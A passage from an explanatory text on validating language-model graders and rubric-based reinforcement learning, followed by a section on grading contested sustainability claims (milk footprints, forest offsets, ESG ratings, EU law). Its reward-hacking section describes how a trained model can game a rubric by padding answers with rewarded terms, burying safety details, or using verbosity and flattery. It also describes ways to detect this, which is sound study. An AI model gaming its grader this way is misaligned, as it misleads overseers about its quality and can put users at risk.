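Next, the model grades the same 300 answers. For each criterion, the developer calculates sensitivity, the share of good answers that the grader passes, and specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails.

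A grader can agree with people on most decisions overall and still be useless on a particular criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch ran Gemini 3 Flash on answers to university chemistry questions that people had already graded. It matched the human verdict on 78.0 per cent of 819 decisions, and on 80.7 per cent when its instructions included five graded examples. In a separate run with a similar overall result, agreement on individual criteria ranged from 97 per cent down to 16 per cent. The lowest agreement was on whether a student had "partially" explained a relationship between two kinds of energy, where the grader kept giving credit that people had not given. The wording may partly explain this, because another criterion covered full explanations, and a student who explains something fully has also explained it partially. On a different criterion, the grader agreed with people 93 per cent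 of the time but had a kappa of zero. Nearly every student met that criterion, so a grader that passed everyone would have done just as well.

The developer should also run the grader several times on the same answers, because a language model can change its verdict from one run to the next. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats an unstable verdict as a sign of a faulty criterion. In its example, a user asks for a new column in a spreadsheet and no changes to the other sheets. One attempt restyles a header on another sheet. The rubric doesn't specify whether restyling counts as a change, so the verdict depends on who grades it.

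Running a grader several times shows where its verdicts are inconsistent but does little about errors it makes every time. Rao and Callison-Burch tested graders on a set of chatbot conversations, taking the majority verdict from three or five runs. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of Gemini and two other models scored 57.1 per cent, while Gemini alone scored 60.4, probably because one of the other two was hardly better than chance. Each set-up was tested only once, so the small differences may be noise.

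Model graders, like human graders, can agree with each other and still be wrong, so their grades still need to be compared with experts' grades. *MIRAGE* (Dongre, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on questions and photographs that the public sent to Ask Extension, a US farming and gardening service. Three language models grade each AI answer against the expert's original reply. Their kappa is mostly between 0.75 and 0.88 on whether an answer names the right plant, pest or disease. But all three read the same expert reply, and comparing a name with a reference is one of the easier tasks for a grader.

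If the developer rewrites the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes, the final test should use new expert-graded answers, since the old ones will make the new instructions look too good. The grader should grade the remaining thousands of answers only after that test. Experts should keep grading a small random share, because a new version of the model being graded may make mistakes that the earlier sample didn't contain.

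### Ranking answers and scoring them

The farm-advice initiative that Collis and colleagues describe compared several automatic graders with agronomists. The agronomists prepared 114 questions and wrote reference answers, drawing partly on 28,896 questions from users of the five services. Several language models answered the questions, and agronomists rated the answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, and how easy they were to act on and to understand.

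Some of the automatic methods counted the words or phrases that an answer shared with the reference, and these scores were low, as the researchers had expected. Another method, embedding similarity, turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are, so texts with similar meanings can score well even if they use different words. The last method, a model grader, was the only one whose scores had at least a low to medium correlation with the agronomists' ratings on more than one of the five qualities.

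The model grader was therefore the best of a weak group. The test was also hard, because the agronomists rated all the models highly and found no significant differences between them, which left little variation for another score to correlate with. Collis and colleagues conclude that a model grader can replace experts for a broad assessment, but that detecting finer differences between models requires more precise methods. A broad assessment wouldn't help someone like Wu, the sesame farmer, who needed a grader to catch one bad answer.

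The advice graded in a Japanese study varied more in quality. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a statistical analysis of rice yields from 28 fields and asked it for advice to farmers. The model then revised its advice ten times, each time after writing code for further analyses. Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 language models from five companies scored all 11 versions on seven qualities, from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). They saw the versions in random order and didn't know which was which. The table gives the average over all seven qualities.

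| | Original version | Best version | Tenth revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (third revision) | 2.64 |
| 14 language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (fourth revision) | 5.18 |

The models scored every quality too high, by 1.4 to 2.3 points, but ranked the versions in roughly the same order as the scientists did. The rank correlation was 0.90 for scientific credibility and 0.58 for clarity, although with only 11 versions the clarity correlation could be due to chance. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust the scores themselves, but that the models can help decide when to stop revising.

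That is reasonable for finding the best version, but a developer who used the models to check whether ten rounds of revision had helped would have got the wrong answer. The scientists scored the tenth revision a point lower than the original, while the models scored it 0.4 points higher. A grader that is too generous by the same amount every time can't cause this mistake, but the gap between the models' scores and the scientists' grew from 1.1 points for the original to 2.5 for the tenth revision.

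The scientists were also too generous when scoring how well the advice considered costs. Those scores rose in both groups as the revisions went on, although the data contained no prices or costs and Claude had made up the economics. The advice did address costs and budgets, which was what the criterion required, so graders could give high marks to economic advice that had no evidence behind it.

Models differed widely in how closely they matched the scientists. The researchers compared the version each model ranked highest with the scientists' choice, on each of the seven qualities and on the average. Gemini 3.0 Pro's choice was within one revision of the scientists' on seven of these eight comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4's on only one. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore suggest that developers have experts score a small pilot and use as graders only models that find the experts' favourite,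 with several grading together. Experts would then check only the version these graders select. The procedure comes from a single case and nobody has validated it. With 14 candidate models and 11 versions, some models will also do well by luck, so the chosen graders need a second test on different advice.

### Where two graders disagree

Two model graders can agree on which system is best while disagreeing about many individual answers. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade three AI research assistants on 65 questions about AI research, using 931 criteria that researchers in the field had written. The graders disagreed in 600 of the 2,793 pairs of verdicts, or 21.5 per cent. The table shows how often they disagreed on different kinds of criteria. Software sorted the criteria by keywords, and a criterion can belong to more than one kind.

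| What the criterion asks for | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis, such as strengths and limitations | 513 | 27.9% |
| An explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| A comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| A list of items | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

The disagreement rate for critical analysis fits the idea that judgement is harder to grade than facts. The rate for quantities doesn't, but it comes from only 30 pairs. No expert decided which grader was right, so we can't tell from these rates how often each grader is wrong. But the graders disagree on 27.9 per cent of the verdicts about critical analysis, and at least one of them is wrong each time, so their two error rates for critical analysis add up to at least 27.9 per cent. Both may also be wrong on some of the verdicts where they agree.

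In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini accepted something that Claude rejected. Both graders ranked the three assistants in the same order overall, with Google's first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third. But they agreed on the order for only 15 of the 65 questions. Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant only with Claude as the grader, so a developer's choice of grader could determine whether it found a clear difference between those two assistants.

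### Length, tone and preference for its own kind

Model graders tend to penalise overlong answers too little. In the rice study, the scientists' score for conciseness fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.3 by the tenth revision, while the models' score fell only from 5.9 to 5.1. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar weakness using 100 artificial chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash identified 14 of the 20 replies labelled too brief but only two of the 14 labelled too long. This is weaker evidence than the scientists' scores because a language model wrote the labels, and a second round of labelling agreed with them only moderately on length.

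A confident tone may mislead a grader in the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity, flattery and self-praise among the weaknesses that models exploit when they are trained on a grader's marks. Self-praise is not quite the same as confidence, but a developer can test for both. The specialist writes two versions of a recipe without acid, one worded cautiously and one described as a proven, laboratory-tested method. The grader should fail both. If it passes the boastful version more often, the wording is affecting its verdicts.

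Researchers also worry that a model prefers answers from its own family. In the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all 11 versions of the rice advice and was the worst at finding the best one. They see this as a sign of favouritism, but the model had no rival's work to mark down. The result shows only that it was bad at ranking its own drafts, which is a good reason not to let it grade them. In the research-assistant experiment, Gemini 3 Flash scored Google's assistant 12 percentage points higher than Claude did, and OpenAI's 15 points higher. If it favoured its own family, the largest gap should have been for Google's assistant.

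Model graders don't always give higher ratings than human experts. In the farm-advice initiative, the model grader's ratings were similar to the agronomists' and sometimes slightly lower. A developer therefore can't correct for bias by subtracting a standard amount and has to measure the bias for each task.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

Once experts have measured sensitivity and specificity, the developer can estimate how many answers are really good. Suppose a share t of a model's answers is good. The grader passes most of these and also lets through some of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

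observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader passes 80 per cent of model A's canning answers and 74 per cent of model B's. Its sensitivity is 95 per cent for both models. It catches 90 per cent of B's bad answers but only 60 per cent of A's, perhaps because A writes long, polished recipes in which a missing ingredient is easy to overlook. The estimates are then

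A: (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

B: (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.64 / 0.85 ≈ 75%

so B is slightly better, although A appeared to lead by six points. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 727 | 753 |
| Good answers that pass | 691 | 715 |
| Bad answers | 273 | 247 |
| Bad answers that pass | 109 | 25 |
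| All answers that pass | 800 | 740 |
| Share of passed answers that are bad | 14% | 3% |

The last row matters most to a cook who sees only answers that passed. The two models are almost equally good, but a passed answer from A is about four times as likely to be bad as one from the other model.

If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, and the two figures added up to more than 100 per cent, the correction would change the scores but not their order. The order can reverse only because the grader's error rates differ between the models. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that such differences can occur, since the gap between their two graders was 15 points for OpenAI's assistant and 4 for xAI's. Differences in the assistants' quality could also explain part of that pattern, so developers should measure the error rates separately for each model they compare.

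Such measurements take a lot of expert work. If experts have checked 100 of A's bad answers and the grader caught 60, the 95 per cent interval for its specificity runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. A's true pass rate could then be anywhere from 67 to 77 per cent, a range that includes B's 75 per cent. To show that B is better, experts would need about 400 bad answers from each model, even if the other figures were exact. They would have to grade roughly 1,500 of A's answers and 1,600 of B's to find that many. By then, they could compare the models about as well using their own marks as using the correction. The correction saves work only if the grader's error rates still hold for many later answers, and a new version of either model may change them.

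Improving the grader's instructions is often cheaper than replacing the grader. Hasanbeig and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade 312 spreadsheets that a benchmark's own checker had found substantially wrong. With a rubric that the model had written from the task alone, it passed 42.6 per cent of them. With a rubric developed by also examining an attempted solution, and with access to information from the correct spreadsheet, it passed 29.5 per cent, nearly a third fewer. These figures are approximate because some of the benchmark's reference spreadsheets were wrong.

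### Training a model on a grader's marks

Developers also use these marks as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the grader replaces a mathematical checker. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science.

A strong language model reads each question with a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labeling each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, then writes 16 answers to the question, and a grader, GPT-4o-mini, marks each answer in one of two ways. In the explicit version, the grader decides yes or no on every criterion, and software adds up the weights of those satisfied and divides by the total weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for a pitfall avoided. For example, an answer that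 meets both essential criteria and one of two important ones, misses the only optional one and avoids the only pitfall gets 3.5 of 4.5 points, a reward of 0.78. In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10.

Finally, a training method called GRPO compares the 16 rewards. It makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If the grader gives all 16 answers two marks too many, the average also rises by two marks, so the training is unaffected. But if the grader is too generous only to long answers, the model learns to write long answers.

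Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, the physicians' benchmark, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the main results from the 2025 version of the study, with rubrics written by GPT-4o.

| Training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| One overall mark, no rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
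| One overall mark, grader sees a reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Rubric, explicit | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Rubric, implicit | 0.319 | 0.366 |

Training with the implicit rubric gives a HealthBench score 28 per cent higher than training on an overall mark alone. In the conference version of the study, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) report relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. These are percentages of a low starting score, so the 28 per cent gain in the table is a rise of 0.07 on a scale that ends at 1.

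A grader that saw the reference answer but no rubric produced a score of 0.316, almost the same as the 0.319 with a rubric. The model that wrote the rubrics had used the same reference answers, so most of the improvement may come from giving the grader expert information in any form. A rubric also shows which criterion an answer failed. When Gunjal and colleagues tested how often graders preferred a good answer to a deliberately damaged one, rubrics helped small graders most.

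Weights matter a lot when a grader decides whether a canning recipe is safe, but they hardly affected training. In a smaller experiment, training with weighted rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 0.372, and training with unweighted ones gave 0.376. Removing the pitfalls gave 0.384. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the language model's pitfalls missed the mistakes that mattered. But HealthBench's overall score is an average, so this experiment can't show whether weights or pitfalls prevent rare, dangerous answers. Replacing the specific rubrics with one generic rubric lowered the score to 0.290.

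### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a model's reward score while the quality that the score should measure gets worse. The toy experiment with arithmetic programs showed that choosing among many candidates can favour bad ones that the verifier overrates. Training increases this risk because the model also learns to produce more such candidates.

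*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The grader may mistakenly give credit for criteria that stronger graders reject, or the rubric may be incomplete, in which case even a perfect grader rewards the wrong thing. For example, a canning rubric might give points for acid, altitude, hot jars and a check of the seals. A model could learn to mention all four in every answer and hide the processing time among advice about labels and storage, which would raise its score while making its recipes harder to follow.

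To detect this, the researchers compared the trained model with the version from before training. Strong language models judged pairs of answers on five qualities, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version when they didn't. The paper says that qualities the rubric doesn't mention can deteriorate, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Using a stronger grader during training reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. The result depends on the judges' overall impressions being a better guide than the rubric. The judges may tolerate long answers, as language models usually do, but that would tend to hide padding in the trained model's answers rather than exaggerate it.

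*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for the problem during training. Every 20 training steps, two graders mark the same answers to questions of a kind that the model hasn't trained on. One grader supplies the training rewards, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. The researchers track the stronger grader's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. Suppose the training grader's score rises from 70 to 85 while the stronger grader's falls from 65 to 60. If the training grader were merely generous, the gap would have stayed at 5 points. Its growth to 25 suggests that the model has learned how to get higher marks from this particular grader.

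*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. It also checks the score on the full rubric, because a remedy could appear to prevent hacking just by slowing down all learning. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. It points out that remedies applied during training leave those defects in place; for example, dropping criteria at random can't add one that the specialist forgot.

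*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trains the rubric writer and the grader in turn, using examples of which answer was preferred. This could produce criteria that nobody had thought of, but if the preferred answers tend to be longer, the system could also learn to favor length.

A second grader is useful even in a small experiment. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on prompts with detailed instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash's marks as the reward. On 81 other prompts, the model's score from the same grader rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of answers, the gain was only 0.023 and was not statistically significant. The gain under Gemini is probably also inflated because they tested ten stages of the training on those 81 prompts and reported the best one. It did not come from longer answers,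 since the answers at that stage were a third shorter than before training.

A falling score from a stronger model is a good reason to stop training, but a rising score doesn't prove that the answers are safe. If neither grader accounts for the effect of altitude on the processing time, a model can get worse on this point without affecting either score. Experts therefore need to grade a sample of answers both before and after training.

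### Whether training on checkable tasks helps with the rest

Developers could avoid many of these problems if training on mathematics also improved a model's advice about canning or fertiliser. In *Where and What to Reward?*, verifier training plateaued on open-ended answers, which is evidence that this transfer is limited, at least for the models and tasks in that study.

In their survey, Han and colleagues describe an experiment that rewarded a model using automatic checks for problems with a fixed answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either kind of reward alone. Because the model trained on both, the experiment doesn't show how much the checkable problems contributed to the open-ended answers.

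There is also some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on rubrics, and the models improved on multiple-choice science questions. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their model on instructions that software can check, such as rules about punctuation. Its results stayed the same or improved on eight of the nine types of instruction, but the overall change was small enough to be due to chance.

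Practice in mathematics could plausibly help a model calculate how much herbicide a 10-hectare field needs, but it wouldn't teach the model facts such as which crops are on the herbicide's label.

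## Grading sustainability claims and other answers on which experts disagree

Developers test a model grader against grades that experts have agreed on, but experts can't agree on some questions. Two auditors may read the same emissions report, make no mistakes, and give opposite verdicts on whether a dairy's milk has a smaller carbon footprint than a rival's. If the developer records only one verdict, a model that gives the opposite one loses marks for an answer that a competent auditor would defend.

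A question is contested when competent, informed people answer it differently for reasons that more facts may not remove. Many disagreements have other causes. One expert may have misread a table, or the question may have left something out, so that the experts assumed different circumstances. The developer therefore has to find out why the experts disagree before deciding how to grade the answers.

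### Finding the reason for a disagreement

The developer first asks both experts to write down their verdict, reasons and sources separately. Five checks follow, with the cheapest first.

1. The experts compare their sources and arithmetic. If one of them finds a mistake and changes her verdict, the cause was an error.
2. Both judge the same fully described case, with details such as the altitude and jar size filled in. If they now agree, the question lacked context.
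3. Each defines the important words in the claim, then judges the claim by the other's definition. If they agree under each definition, they only meant different things.
4. Each gives a probability for something measurable, such as whether 30 kilograms more nitrogen per hectare would pay for itself this year. If their probabilities differ, the evidence is too thin to settle the matter.
5. Both suppose that they know how everything will turn out. If they would still recommend different things, they have different values.

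| Reason | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One canning specialist takes the amount of vinegar from a leaflet that gives a quarter of the tested amount | Gives the correct amount |
| Missing context | One specialist says 35 minutes and another says 50, because they have different altitudes in mind | Asks for the altitude, or gives the time for each |
| Different definitions | One auditor counts only a kettle's factory emissions, and another adds the electricity for boiling water | Gives a verdict for each definition |
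| Thin evidence | Two agronomists disagree about whether more nitrogen will pay | States a probability and what it is based on |
| Different values | One agronomist puts yield first, and another clean groundwater | Describes both positions fairly and what each would recommend |

A dispute can have several of these causes, so the developer should go through all five checks even if the first one finds a mistake. People also sometimes argue about facts when their real objection is to something else. An auditor who thinks companies should cut their own emissions rather than pay others to do so may criticise a forest project's tree counts. The last check reveals this. If she would reject the "carbon neutral" label even with perfect proof that the project worked, a better tree count won't change her verdict.

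The developer should identify the type of question before grading answers, because a model can also err by reporting disagreement where experts agree. "Experts differ on whether to acidify tomatoes" sounds balanced, but it could lead a cook to leave out the acid.

### A carbon claim about milk

Suppose a dairy farm emits greenhouse gases equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Each year it sells 800,000 kilograms of milk, and beef from calves and old cows. The farm advertises that its milk has a lower footprint than a rival's, which is equivalent to 1.0 kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilogram of milk. These figures are invented.

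The cows produce both the milk and the beef, so an auditor has to decide how much of the 1,000 tonnes to charge to each. One method divides the emissions in proportion to income. If milk brings in 90 per cent of the farm's income, its footprint is

0.90 × 1,000,000 / 800,000 ≈ 1.13 kg per kg.

Another method divides them according to how much of the cows' feed energy goes into making milk and how much into growth. If 75 per cent goes into milk, the footprint is

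0.75 × 1,000,000 / 800,000 ≈ 0.94 kg per kg.

If the rival sells so little beef that its figure is about 1.0 by either method, the farm's claim is false when the auditor splits emissions by income and true when she splits them by feed energy. The verdict changes when milk's share is 80 per cent.

Better instruments wouldn't settle this. Sensors on every cow might show that the farm emits 1,050 tonnes, but they couldn't measure how much of that belongs to the milk, because the same cows produce both milk and beef. Some methods still suit a particular purpose better than others. Someone who wants to know what would happen if people drank less milk also has to ask what would replace the farm's beef. If other farms would emit 300 tonnes to produce the same amount of beef, the milk is responsible for 700 tonnes by this method, or 0.88 kilograms per kilogram. This third method relies on an estimate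 of what would have happened otherwise, so the auditors could agree to use it and still disagree about the result.

Some apparent disputes about method are just errors. If the rival also sells beef, the grader has to find out which method produced the rival's figure of 1.0. Suppose each method gives the same percentages on both farms. If the rival assigned 75 per cent of its emissions to milk, assigning 90 per cent would raise its figure to 1.2, so the farm's milk has the lower footprint by either method. If the rival assigned 90 per cent, assigning 75 per cent would lower its figure to 0.83, so the farm's milk has the higher footprint by either method. A farm that compares its own 0.94 with a rival's figure from the other method has made a mistake that an auditor can correct.

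An auditor can also check that the parts add up to the total. If the farm assigns 75 per cent of its 1,000 tonnes to milk when it advertises milk, and 10 per cent to beef when it advertises beef, it has accounted for only 850 tonnes and left out 150, whichever method is right.

A rubric for this question could give points for naming the two methods, calculating both figures and asking how the rival calculated its own. It could also fail any answer that gives an unconditional yes or no, regardless of its other points. Half the auditors might say yes, but a shopper who hears only "yes" doesn't learn that the verdict depends on how beef is treated in the calculation.

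### What a forest credit is worth

Now suppose that the farm charges 900 tonnes to its milk, buys 900 carbon credits from a forest project and calls the milk "carbon neutral". Each credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide that the project kept out of the air. The project calculates its credits as

credits = (predicted loss − observed loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare.

The predicted loss, or baseline, is an estimate of how much forest people would have cleared without the project. Suppose the project predicts a loss of 200 hectares, satellites show a loss of 50, and each hectare holds the equivalent of 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project can then sell 150 × 400, or 60,000 credits. But if people would have cleared only 75 hectares without the project, it saved 25 hectares, or 10,000 tonnes. Each credit would then offset a sixth of a tonne, and the farm's 900 credits would offset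 only 150 tonnes.

Researchers can estimate the unobservable baseline from similar forests that had no project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (Thales West and colleagues, 2023) does this for 26 projects in six countries. For each project, West and colleagues combined several unprotected areas into a comparison whose earlier deforestation matched that of the project area. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. The 18 projects with enough information to compare credits were expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.4 million of those, about 6 per cent, corresponded to real reductions.

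Verra, which runs the main certification programme for such projects, objected that the comparison areas didn't properly reflect local causes of deforestation. The concern is reasonable, since a forest beside a new road faces different pressures from one a day's walk away. But the study's comparisons were at least based on actual deforestation elsewhere, whereas developers rely on predictions and have more credits to sell if they predict a higher loss. The results are good evidence that many credits represented much less than a tonne of avoided emissions, but they don't show exactly how much any particular credit represented.

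An answer about the farm's 900 credits should therefore give a probability or a range, with reasons. It could say that the credits probably represent much less than 900 tonnes, and that a recent independent comparison for this project would be better evidence than the average for 18 others. Even if such a comparison confirmed all 900 tonnes, the auditors might disagree about whether paying for a forest makes milk neutral.

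### Why company ratings diverge

Rating agencies also disagree when they score whole companies for investors on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* and found that the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The agencies don't all try to measure the same thing, so there may well be no one true ranking of companies. If there were, the six agencies' average correlation with it could be at most about 0.79, by the formula used for the pig judges' maximum accuracy.

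Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to find out why their ratings differed. Differences in scope, where one agency counts something like lobbying and another leaves it out, explained 38 per cent of the divergence. Differences in weight, where agencies give the same things different importance, explained only 6 per cent. The remaining 56 per cent came from differences in measurement. For example, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave each year, and another by how many take it to court.

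Differences in weight explain only 6 per cent of the divergence, but values may explain more, because scope also reflects views about what matters. Measurement explains over half, but that share need not consist of errors, since one agency may accurately record a company's staff turnover and another its court cases.

The study also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in individual categories. A developer who treated one agency's ten category scores as ten independent checks would therefore overestimate the strength of the evidence.

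### Software that looks for greenwashing

Greenwashing means misleading people about how environmentally responsible a product or company is. Researchers have tried to detect it automatically in company reports, and *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) surveys 61 works on the subject. Models do very well at some of the simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a passage is about climate, but keyword searches often do well too, which suggests that these tasks don't require much understanding.

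The models do worse at tasks that require judgement, such as telling a specific commitment from a vague one. Human annotators often disagree on these tasks too, so a model's score depends partly on whose labels the researchers used. Calamai and colleagues add that few studies report how uncertain their results are, and only a minority compare their models with simple alternatives such as always choosing the most common label.

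The survey by Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases. Most researchers instead try to detect features that might accompany greenwashing, such as vague wording or an overly positive tone. A detector of vague wording would flag an honest farmer who writes that he tries to look after his land, but pass a company that falsely claims to have cut its emissions by 31.4 per cent. Calamai and colleagues recommend building a dataset from the findings of courts, regulators and investigative journalists. Its labels would be better supported, but regulators investigate only some companies, and one that nobody has investigated isn't necessarily honest.

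Labelling vague claims can be useful if nobody mistakes the labels for proof. Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, collected 2,004 statements from the sustainability reports of companies listed in Singapore. For each topic in a statement, annotators recorded whether the company had done something ("implemented"), planned to do something, or left this unclear ("indeterminate"). They labelled 885 of 2,723 topics, about a third, as indeterminate. The labels describe only what a company wrote, so a false claim to have installed solar panels would still count as implemented. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset can't definitively detect greenwashing.

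Their five annotators, all sustainability researchers, first had to label at least 95 per cent of a trial sample correctly. They then flagged any statement they were unsure about, discussed the flagged statements every three days, and took a majority vote if they still disagreed. The discussions could correct mistakes and clarify the guidelines. But unless the researchers also publish the votes, a label decided by three votes to two looks the same as one that nobody questioned.

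Researchers who measure greenwashing directly also have to choose between definitions. *DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures. One divides the number of promotional green terms in a company's report by one plus the number of terms describing real action. The other uses ratings. It puts how much a company discloses and its environmental performance on the same scale, then subtracts performance from disclosure.

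These measures can rank the same companies differently. Suppose company A uses 30 promotional terms and 9 about real action, while company B uses 8 and 3. On the first measure, A scores 30/10 = 3 and B scores 8/4 = 2, so A looks worse. Now suppose A's disclosure is 1 standard deviation above average and its performance is 1.5 above, while B's disclosure is 0.5 above and its performance is 0.5 below. On the second measure, A scores −0.5 and B scores 1, so only B counts as a greenwasher.

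Xu and colleagues had a language model find green terms in 9,369 annual reports by Chinese companies and judge whether the company had acted on each one. They combined the results with environmental ratings to label some companies greenwashers, and found that these companies were more likely to receive environmental penalties. The link to penalties is better evidence for the measure than agreement with another vagueness detector, because the penalties came from outside the reports. But authorities can penalise a company for polluting a river even if it never claimed to be green. The penalties therefore support using the measure to decide which companies to inspect, but they don't show that any particular company misled anyone.

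### What EU law allows a seller to claim

Since 27 September 2026, EU member states have had to apply rules based on *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024). These ban calling a product "carbon neutral", or otherwise claiming that it has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact, on the basis of offsets. Its stated reasons are that paying for reductions elsewhere is not equivalent to reducing the product's own emissions, and that such claims make people think the product has no impact.

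Sellers also may not use general terms such as "eco-friendly" or "climate friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for example with the EU Ecolabel. The ban doesn't apply if they make the claim specific in the same place. "Climate-friendly packaging" is too general, but "100 % of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources" is specific enough, although the seller still needs evidence for it. A promise such as "carbon neutral by 2040" needs a detailed, realistic and funded public plan, and an independent expert has to check progress regularly.

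The bans make the grader's question easier, because the farm's own documents show whether its "carbon neutral" label relies on credits, and the grader doesn't have to estimate how much forest the credits saved. Slaughter and May's *Blacklisted In Brussels* (2026) explains that regulators used to have to show that a misleading environmental claim was likely to change the average consumer's decision, but no longer have to show this for the practices that are now banned outright.

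The table applies the rules to some wordings the dairy farm might consider.

| Wording | Position under the EU rules | What its truth depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Carbon neutral milk", because of credits | Banned | The method, the forest baseline and the meaning of "neutral" |
| "Our farm business is carbon neutral", with its use of credits explained alongside | Outside the ban on offset claims for products, but still illegal if misleading | The farm's total emissions, the forest baseline and the meaning of "neutral" |
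| "We bought 900 credits from a forest project" | Allowed if the presentation isn't misleading | The farm's receipts |
| "Climate-friendly milk", with no explanation | Banned without recognised excellent performance | What "friendly" means |

The second row follows the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), according to which the ban on offset claims covers claims about products but not claims about a company as a whole. The document isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. If the Commission is right, a claim based on the same forest credits can be banned automatically when it is about a product but judged case by case when it is about the whole company.

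A ban therefore doesn't prove that a claim is false. If each of the farm's credits saved a full tonne, an auditor who accepts offsets would call the claim "carbon neutral milk" true, but the farm would still break the law by printing it. Conversely, the farm may truthfully announce that it bought 900 credits even if nobody had ever planned to cut down the forest.

Companies can also comply by changing their wording without changing the product. Lufthansa renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare" and said the new name reflected new rules on environmental communication, according to Legal 500's *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead* (2026).

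In March 2023, the European Commission proposed another law, the Green Claims Directive, which would have come closer to settling what counts as evidence. According to Loyens & Loeff's *ESG Update* (2026), companies would have had to support their claims with recognised scientific evidence, consider impacts over a product's whole life, and have an independent party verify the claims. The European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims* records that the Commission announced on 20 June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and that the final round of negotiations, due three days later, was cancelled. The proposal then remained pending for more than a year.

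On 4 November 2026 the Commission again announced that it would withdraw the proposal, because it didn't expect enough support from member states within a reasonable time (Jones Day, *EU Commission Abandons Plans For The Green Claims Directive*, 2026). Loyens & Loeff point out that the directive formally remains pending until the Commission completes the withdrawal, which it plans to do within six months. Some commentators already call it dead. In August, before the new rules applied, Gros's *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (2026) reported that companies would be barred from making unfounded claims but would lack a clear way to prove a claim true.

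More detailed rules could still have been useful for questions like the one about milk. If a law required every dairy to divide emissions by feed energy, shoppers could compare the figures on two cartons. The law would set a convention, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on, and an economist could still think that dividing by income was better. The preamble to Directive 2024/825 calls for comparisons based on a common method and common assumptions, but it doesn't specify a method for milk.

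A grader should therefore mark whether a farm may print a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Whether the farm may print it also depends on the country and the date. By late October 2026, only 21 of the 27 EU member states had notified the Commission of their national rules, according to Slaughter and May, and the United Kingdom still judges most green claims case by case.

### Turning disagreement into a grade

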